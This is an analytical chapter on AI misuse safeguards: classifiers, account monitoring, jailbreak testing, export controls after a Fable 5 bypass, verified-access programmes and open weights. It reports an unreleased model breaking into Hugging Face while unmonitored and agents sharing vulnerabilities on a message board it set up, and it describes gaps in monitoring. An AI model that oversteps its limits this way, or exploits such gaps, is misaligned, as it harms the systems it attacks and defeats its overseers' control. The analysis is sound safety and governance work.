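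*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less computation and works in two stages. A lightweight detector reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. This classifier reads the request and the answer together, because some harmful answers look harmless without the request. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

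Using two stages saves computation because the heavier stage rarely runs. Suppose the light detector adds 0.5% to the model's computation and passes on 1 exchange in 100, and the second stage uses half as much computation as the model. The second stage then adds another 0.5% on average, for a total of 1%. Running it on every exchange would add 50%.

The low refusal rate is also partly due to the subject. Both systems are designed to block help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, which rarely come up in ordinary use. Hacking is harder to classify because much ordinary programming resembles it. No classifier will catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter using much less computation than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

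### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise 99 true alarms and 99,999 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real.

Catching the last malicious request would hardly change this ratio. Reducing the false-positive rate would, as these figures for the same traffic show:

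| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 50% |

The middle row uses the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. At that rate, about 50 harmless requests still trigger an alarm for every malicious one.

Whether these false alarms matter depends on what the host does with an alarm. If the host only blocks the request, 100,000 false alarms mean that 1 harmless request in 100 goes unanswered, which may be tolerable if it stops a catastrophe. An alarm from this classifier raises the chance of malice from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is far above the one-in-a-million threshold for blocking a pathogen protocol in the earlier illustration, but below the threshold of about 1% for blocking a business email.

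Staff would need more than 3,300 hours to review every alarm at two minutes each, and would find a malicious request about once every 34 hours. Banning every flagged user would be worse, because it would ban roughly a thousand innocent people for each malicious request.

### Why whole accounts are easier to judge

Alarms are far more informative when a host counts them by account. Suppose the same 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and that five attackers sent all the malicious requests, 20 each. Honest accounts will average one false alarm each. If false alarms are random, the chance that an honest account has ten or more is less than one in ten million, while each attacker will have about 20. A host that reviews only accounts with at least ten alarms will find all five attackers and almost certainly no honest accounts.

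In practice, though, false alarms cluster on virologists, security researchers and others whose honest work resembles misuse. In the extreme case, 1,000 honest specialists would trigger the classifier with every request and account for all of the roughly 100,000 false alarms. The review queue would then hold 1,005 accounts. Only five would be malicious, but staff could spend half an hour on each account and finish in about 500 hours. They would also have a hundred requests per account to judge from instead of one, and in many cases an employer's name.

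Account records also allow milder responses than a ban. OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted users, withdraw the most dangerous abilities, or suspend the account. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of its customers, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the whole product. The host in the fraud case lacked this identifier.

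None of this works unless the host keeps records. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers and traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers still lose some privacy, which a law firm or hospital may find hard to accept. A patient attacker could also outlast the 30-day window by leaving five weeks between the suspicious parts of a project.

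### Claude Fable 5: one set of weights, two products

Fable 5 is the fullest public example of a developer relying on classifiers instead of weakening a model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some of the safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable therefore had the dangerous abilities too, and the classifiers were the main thing preventing the public from using them.

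The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, handled it instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the rest.

Individual users' rates would have differed widely from that average. Most requests about biology or chemistry fell back, so a biologist would have triggered the safeguards far more often than a novelist, who might never have triggered them. The average was also much higher than the 0.05% of traffic that the 2026 classifiers refused in Anthropic's earlier research, although the figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

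Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block partly because of the gene-therapy test mentioned earlier, in which models of this class, with no training for the task, outperformed specialised protein models. In effect, Anthropic could not yet tell which biology requests were dangerous, so it blocked nearly all of them.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's hacking classifiers strict. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

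A classifier with a safety margin also blocks harmless requests that are close to harmful ones. Many jailbreaks shift the classifier's boundary only a little, so someone who gets past it usually reaches only those harmless requests. The margin disadvantages only honest users, who see the model decline reasonable requests. Anthropic accepted this so that it could release the model sooner. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed access for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about viruses or exploits.

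In pre-launch testing, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another tester combined single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. These are strong results against known techniques and attackers with limited time, but criminals who stand to make millions from a working attack may be more persistent.

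### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The order barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

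According to Anthropic, the bypass exposed nothing that people couldn't get elsewhere. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could also write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest models. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others could check it because most of these models were generally available. The government's concern was still understandable, because officials faced a three-day-old model with exceptional hacking ability and evidence of a gap in its safeguards, and they could not immediately be sure how large the gap was.

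Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though Anthropic says the technique had let through only routine defensive work.

On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Because all use of the model ran through one company, that company could install a better classifier for every user within weeks, but a single government order could also cut off every user in an afternoon.

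Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

| Criterion | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
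| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | One technique works for many offensive tasks |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The draft would have given both sides a common vocabulary in June, which would have been useful even if they had still disagreed about the scores. The proposal leaves open how to combine the four scores, and that could decide the hardest cases, such as a narrow jailbreak that gives experts a great deal of help. A jailbreak's capability score will also fall each year as weaker models improve, although the harm it allows may be just as large.

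Anthropic says it will begin to deploy countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock, and it now lets security researchers submit suspected hacking jailbreaks for review.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

When Fable returned in July, some users thought it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, recounts that an outside benchmarking firm soon traced this impression to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, not to a change in the weights. Users can't easily tell a model that often falls back to another model from one that has become worse.

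Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards on August 7. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. After the change, users could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

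A reduction of this size suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks had protected nobody, as Anthropic had largely expected. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but it did not report how many dangerous requests each version missed. The 85% is therefore a better measure of the benefit to users than of the effect on safety. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

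Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same biology safeguards and revised ones for hacking. The model could now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which the June classifiers had blocked as ambiguous. Anthropic widened the safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but it also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A more accurate classifier could have produced fewer false positives despite the wider margin. The system card also counts as false positives only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that the margin blocks on purpose.

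The same release gave a rare measurement of how much hacking classifiers reduce performance on work unrelated to hacking. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The two models have identical weights, so the gap comes from the safeguards. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. A fallback limits the capability of the model that answers, but a weaker model may also be easier to manipulate, so it needs its own safeguards.

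The arrangement is still in place in Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the version that everyone can use. Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for the other version.

### OpenAI's layers and what monitoring costs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3, 2026, with safeguards both in the model and around it. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework, which means roughly that it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

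The misuse monitor for Astra has two tiers, much like Anthropic's newer classifiers. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules identifies what kind of risk, if any, the answer poses and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. In some higher-risk uses, detectors also monitor Astra's activations. When they find a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether it should resume. OpenAI blocks users outside its programme for vetted defenders from running large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and from building chained exploits.

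OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts more weight on the model's own refusals than Anthropic's description of Fable does. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, the model follows stricter rules and also refuses most dual-use requests.

Two layers help most if they fail on different requests. If the model lets through 8.5% of jailbreaks and a monitor catches nine in ten of those, fewer than 1% succeed. But if the same trick fools both layers, the monitor adds little. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers. That should make their mistakes less alike, though both are still trained on OpenAI's idea of what is dangerous.

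OpenAI runs another monitor for misalignment, where the model itself does something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or moving private data. This monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. It is the part of OpenAI's monitoring with a published compute figure, though it is not mainly a defence against misuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the internal version uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, with wide variation between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions only a "significant compute cost" for the version that monitors customers' use.

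The 20% is far above the 1% or so that Anthropic's newer classifiers add. The comparison is loose, because following an agent through hours of actions takes more computation than checking whether an answer concerns a pathogen. It still suggests that monitoring will take more computation as people give models longer tasks.

When monitoring is expensive, companies are tempted to leave gaps in it, as OpenAI learned before Astra's release. During a test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that no monitoring was running on that model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

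OpenAI's monitoring of customers has some gaps. The misalignment monitor covers ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's main interface for developers, but not an older interface in which Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the main interface carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot link them into a single history or pause the conversation. OpenAI has also kept its promise to some customers to retain none of their data, whereas Anthropic requires data to be retained for 30 days for its strongest models. This gives those OpenAI customers more privacy but leaves OpenAI with less information when it needs to explain why it stopped a task. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

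### Google's adjustable filters

Google leaves more of the decision about what to block to the companies that build on its models. In 2025, its documentation for the Gemini API, the interface through which developers use Gemini, described filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Developers could set how readily each filter blocked content, or turn it off. They could not turn off protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children.

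Filters that developers can adjust suit harms that depend on the audience, since a crime novelist and a homework app for ten-year-olds need different rules. They work much less well against catastrophic misuse, because an attacker who signs up as a developer controls the settings. The filters also block text based on how likely it is to be harmful, not how bad the harm would be. A filter may therefore block a text that is almost certainly a mild insult and pass one with a small chance of being seriously dangerous. Applying the rule for single requests, which multiplies the chance of malice by the size of the harm, would often lead to the opposite decision.

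For severe risks, Google relies on a separate policy, its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024. The framework defines levels of ability, for example in hacking or biological weapons, at which a model needs stronger protection against misuse. It is more specific about when Google must act than about what Google must do.

According to the 2025 documentation, Google also keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to detect abuse. Automated systems search them for violations, and authorised staff can examine what the systems find. Google may then contact the customer, limit or suspend access, or close the account. Keeping records for 55 days instead of 30 gives Google a better chance of noticing misuse that develops slowly, but it reduces privacy further. The documentation gives no figure for the cost of monitoring.

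Google's security researchers also start with known hackers and look for their use of Gemini. *AI Threat Tracker*, a November 2025 report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes an operator linked to China whom Gemini refused to help until the operator gave a false reason for the request. Google cut off the operator's access and used the case to improve both its classifiers and the model. As is typical of account-level defence, this response came too late to prevent the first misuse but made the next one harder.

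### What outside testers found

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test these safeguards before and after release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Anthropic reports that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief first round of testing. The American institute, CAISI, tested Fable's classifiers from before and after the June repair and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong".

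These findings are compatible, because safeguards can be very hard to break and still break under enough expert effort. Developers no longer promise that they won't. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Like other defences that rely on detection, this works better against fraud than against weapons development, although building a weapon would probably take repeated help over weeks.

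OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, one part of which used the equivalent of 200,000 hours (about 23 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

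Independent tests of biology safeguards show the trade-off between catching misuse and serving honest users. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gave each model harmful requests that it should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. By Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 66 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, and Astra about 18 times. Astra is less selective but misses about half as many harmful requests, which is probably a good trade-off for pathogens.

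SecureBio's later work shows why a host should test each layer separately. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model, with the same weights but different safeguards, on requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused, which meant that the model's own training contributed almost nothing to the refusals on this task. Testing only the complete product would have missed this. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI had supplied an updated version by the time it released the model on November 17. The updated version refused every such request even without the classifiers.

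## Giving some users more than others

A classifier that treats all users alike has to give a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang the same answer when both ask for a working exploit. The text of a request cannot show intent, but evidence about who sent it might. Verified access gives checked users capabilities that the host blocks for the general public.

Such evidence can change what the host should do under the rule for single requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 20 requests for a working exploit is malicious, that answering an attacker does 10,000 units of harm, and that answering an honest user brings 100 units of benefit. The expected harm of answering exceeds the expected benefit when the chance of malice is above about 1%, so the host should block. Now suppose that half of the honest users can prove they work in security, but only 1 in 200 attackers can. Among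 users with that proof, the chance of malice falls to about 1 in 1,900, and the host should answer. Among everyone else it rises to nearly 1 in 10, because many honest users have left the group, so offering verification also strengthens the case for being strict with unverified users.

The same proof would barely be enough for the pathogen protocol in the earlier illustration, because it would cut the chance of malice from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, the break-even point. A host that accepts a credential for help with hacking therefore has no reason to accept an equally strong one for help with pathogens.

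### From structured access to credentials

The governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an earlier form of the idea, structured access, in 2022. The developer keeps the model on servers it controls instead of publishing it, and people use it remotely. This lets the developer limit what users do with the model and prevent them from altering it. Because the developer can check a user's account before the model answers, structured access also allows different rules for different people, though it does not require them.

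Wybitul proposes a procedure for this. The host first defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each requires, so users can obtain them in advance. A classifier then determines whether the model's answer falls into one of the categories. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the matching credential.

The initial version would have only two categories. General programming and everyday questions would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof of an institutional affiliation, meaning a work email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Outside firms that already verify identities would do the checking. The system would then respond in one of these ways:

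| Answer | User without the credential | User with the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answer | Answer |
| Clearly in a risk category | Refuse, and explain which credential is missing | Answer, and keep a log |
| Borderline | Answer, log in more detail and review later | Answer, and keep a log |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse | Refuse |

The system sorts answers by subject, which also makes it harder to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Any answer about advanced virology requires the credential, even if the question looks harmless on its own. But a curious student with no affiliation loses access to the same material.

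Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, a small module would learn from the texts in one risk category, and a gate would switch it on whenever the model needed that knowledge. The host would watch the gate and check the user's credentials when it opened. This resembles the masking method that stores dangerous knowledge in one part of a network, except that the developer guards the part instead of deleting it. The host would not have to rely on a classifier much weaker than the model it checks. But nobody had shown that this works in large models, and the developer would have to choose the categories before training. No experiments support the proposal, and it leaves the choice of credentials largely open, so the programmes that companies now run are a better test of the idea.

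### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, as the only way for outsiders to use Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) quotes the company calling it "an urgent attempt to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes." Anthropic picked the partners rather than admitting applicants who passed a published test. It chose partners that maintain critical infrastructure or widely used software, where, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a successful attack would be catastrophic.

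About 40 organisations had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had it, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying to join. Anthropic still held back from general release on the grounds that nobody in the industry had yet built robust enough safeguards against misuse, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

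Anthropic reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in its April release of Firefox, more than 20 times its monthly average. Those fixes protect everyone who uses Firefox, including people who could never have qualified for access. This is the best argument for starting with a few maintainers of common software, although doing so doesn't help the many companies that run old or custom-built programs.

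### The programmes that take applications

Anthropic and OpenAI also run programmes that security professionals can apply to. OpenAI announced the first version of its programme, now called Daybreak, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on February 5, 2026, two months before Glasswing. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, and from OpenAI's guidance for applicants. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

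| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID or business registration, and the applicant's security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Also professional certifications, accreditation or past work, and that staff have had background checks |
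| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Tests of those systems, research on the most severe techniques | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models | Identity or business records, and the intended use |
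| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to special hacking models | Stronger verification and a separate approval |

Anthropic sets no default limit on users in its Defense tier, but an organisation can admit at most 75 people to the Red Team tier and 25 to the Specialized tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. OpenAI's guidance for applicants contains no comparable limits on user numbers.

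Approved users still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), extortion, physical damage and election interference. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* describes a version of OpenAI's programme that still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems without permission. Anthropic's approval for security work also leaves its biology safeguards fully in place. Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which makes sense because a certificate in penetration testing doesn't show that someone should get help with biological viruses.

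OpenAI measured how much each tier changes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports what share of advanced hacking requests, such as requests to gain higher privileges on a machine, each version of its models would answer:

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
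| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue turns off the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model answered almost none of these extra requests because its refusal training still blocked them. OpenAI had to train another version to reduce those refusals. Blue presumably helps more with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for. A developer that trains a model to refuse dual-use work therefore can't fully serve verified users just by turning off a filter. Anthropic uses the same weights for Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards around them, which is simpler in this respect but makes the filters more important.

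The special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was not clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Red access seems to expand what users are allowed to do with the model more than it improves the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI also requires stricter approval for its newer models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which needs Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, introduced a stronger hacking model that even Red organisations need separate approval to use. Anthropic instead includes its most capable models in every tier and varies the safeguards around them.

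### A credential is not a promise

Verification can establish that an applicant is a penetration tester with eight years' experience, but not that he will attack only the systems his client owns. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should help when an agent would otherwise go beyond that scope but helps less when a user lies about it.

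The companies therefore combine credentials with logging. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, apart from organisations with an existing exemption, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Verified users have also given the company their real name and employer, so they risk their careers and possibly prosecution if they misuse the model. This probably deters professionals more than it would an anonymous criminal. It does little to deter someone who plans a single catastrophic act and doesn't care about being caught.

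Someone else may also get hold of a trusted account. Thieves have more reason to steal a verified account than an ordinary one, and the risk grows with the number of users. If, for illustration, each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account each year, a programme with 1,000 users would average one such loss a year, and a programme with 100,000 users would average 100. This risk explains why the companies ask for so much account security. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key and disables password sign-in. Anthropic requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let their software reach its models, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

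Account sharing is harder to stop than account theft, because the account holder cooperates. One of Anthropic's misuse cases involved a customer of an unauthorised reseller, so a market for resold access already exists. The seat limits help, since a company with 25 seats is less likely to lend one to a friend. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies.

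Security firms have a legitimate reason to use the models on behalf of clients, but this raises a version of the same problem. If a client can type prompts, the provider has checked the firm but not the person typing, much as the host in the fraud case could not see who was using the writing assistant. Anthropic lets firms apply to offer services in which their own staff operate the model, and defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from passing access on, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI allows selected companies, including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, to build the models into products and services.

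### Who gets left out

Large organisations can meet these requirements more easily than small ones. Anthropic has a route for small testing firms without a well-known accreditation, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. A researcher who works alone, however skilled, cannot apply for the Red Team tier or for Daybreak Red.

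Automated checks can also reject people who should qualify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved him at once, but OpenAI had rejected his individual application even though its identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff told him they couldn't escalate the case. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and he suspected a software fault. But letting applicants appeal to someone who can look at the evidence would cost little compared with the rest of the system.

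Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These are sensible concerns about diversion, but they mean that a hospital may be refused help because its country has an intrusive government, even though criminals in that country can still attack it.

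Cost is another barrier. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) found in June that high prices and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the best American models consistently. Experts told Axios that firms can defend themselves without such models, which weakens the objection, but it still applies to those who write software that others depend on. In September, OpenAI promised in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to provide $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. This will help a water company that cannot afford the model, but not an applicant whom OpenAI has rejected.

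### Who decides who is a defender

The developer decides who gets access in all these programmes, which gives it power over an industry where it also sells products. Axios calls the AI companies cybersecurity's "kingmakers", since a security firm with access may find flaws that its competitors cannot. A developer could favour large customers or exclude a researcher who had embarrassed it, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary caution.

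Outside verifiers only partly solve the problem. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona first confirms that a business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then decides whether the business is suitable, so the contested question stays with the developer. The US government's role in Anthropic's highest tier does add an outside judgement, but the government has its own interests, which foreign defenders may not share. After the government forced Anthropic to suspend its models in June, dozens of security leaders warned that the suspension might weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

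Published criteria would probably help more. Anthropic now lists the accreditations and documents it accepts, many of them from independent professional bodies, so applicants can see what they are missing. It still reserves the right to refuse someone who meets the criteria. Under a stronger arrangement, a professional body would decide who qualifies, and the developer could refuse only for stated reasons. Pharmacies similarly rely on a medical register without choosing the doctors on it.

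The companies' other reply to these complaints is to expand access in stages, which they have largely done. Anthropic went from about 40 chosen organisations in April to open applications for individuals in October, and each stage let it observe a limited number of users before admitting more. Verified access to hacking ability is best understood as a head start for defenders, because attackers may get similar models elsewhere. Expanding in stages shortens that head start for some defenders, since those admitted in October have had less time to prepare than those admitted in April.

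### Keeping a model inside the company

The most restrictive version of verified access admits only the developer's own staff. Axios reported in November 2026 that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

That response is right, and an earlier incident at OpenAI illustrates it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and no malicious customer was involved. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees later said that the agents had set up a message board to share information about vulnerabilities. Keeping a model internal removes the risk from outside users but not from the model's own behaviour, a dishonest employee or a thief who copies the weights. It may also weaken oversight, because staff are tempted to trust a system that no customer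 can reach, and outside testers may never see it.

Keeping a model for internal use also gives one company an ability that no outside defender has. The company could find and report flaws in other people's software, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, but it could not know every system as well as the people who run it. If a developer lacks adequate safeguards for even a small group of users, it still makes sense to hold the model back while it builds them, provided that it monitors its own staff's use at least as closely as it would monitor customers'.

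### Which abilities suit verified access

Verified access works best for abilities that an identifiable profession values highly and the public rarely needs. Exploit development is a good example. Penetration testers have employers, certifications and published work that a provider can check, and most people will never need an exploit, so strict rules for everyone else do little harm. Someone approved by mistake could do serious damage, but defenders can often repair it, and the benefit to honest users is large.

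Advanced virology also has a small, recognisable profession, with laboratories and institutions that can vouch for their members. But one mistake could do so much harm that affiliation alone is too little evidence. A host might reasonably also require approval for a particular project, and withhold the most dangerous methods from everyone. Toxicology is harder, because doctors can prove who they are but a parent whose child has swallowed something cannot wait two days for approval. The general version therefore has to keep answering questions about symptoms and treatment, and restrict only help with producing poisons to users with credentials.

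Verifying users would do almost nothing to prevent the fraudster's email. Nearly everyone writes business letters, so a host would have to check almost all its users, and a fraudster with a valid passport would pass.

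## When anyone can download the model

Classifiers, account bans and verified access all depend on a host that can refuse to run the model for someone. Moonshot gave up that control when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without Moonshot's permission or knowledge.

### What survives publication

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities. Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for a news agency, list its protections: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. The other two run on a host's servers, so someone who runs the model themselves can leave them out.

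| Safeguard | Model on a commercial host | Model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and monitoring | Work if the host runs them | Gone |
| Account bans and verified access | Work if the host checks its customers | Gone |
| Refusal training | Works until someone gets past it | The user can remove it cheaply |
| Filtered training data | Works | Works until someone supplies the missing material |
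| Mail filters, patches, DNA screening | Work | Work |

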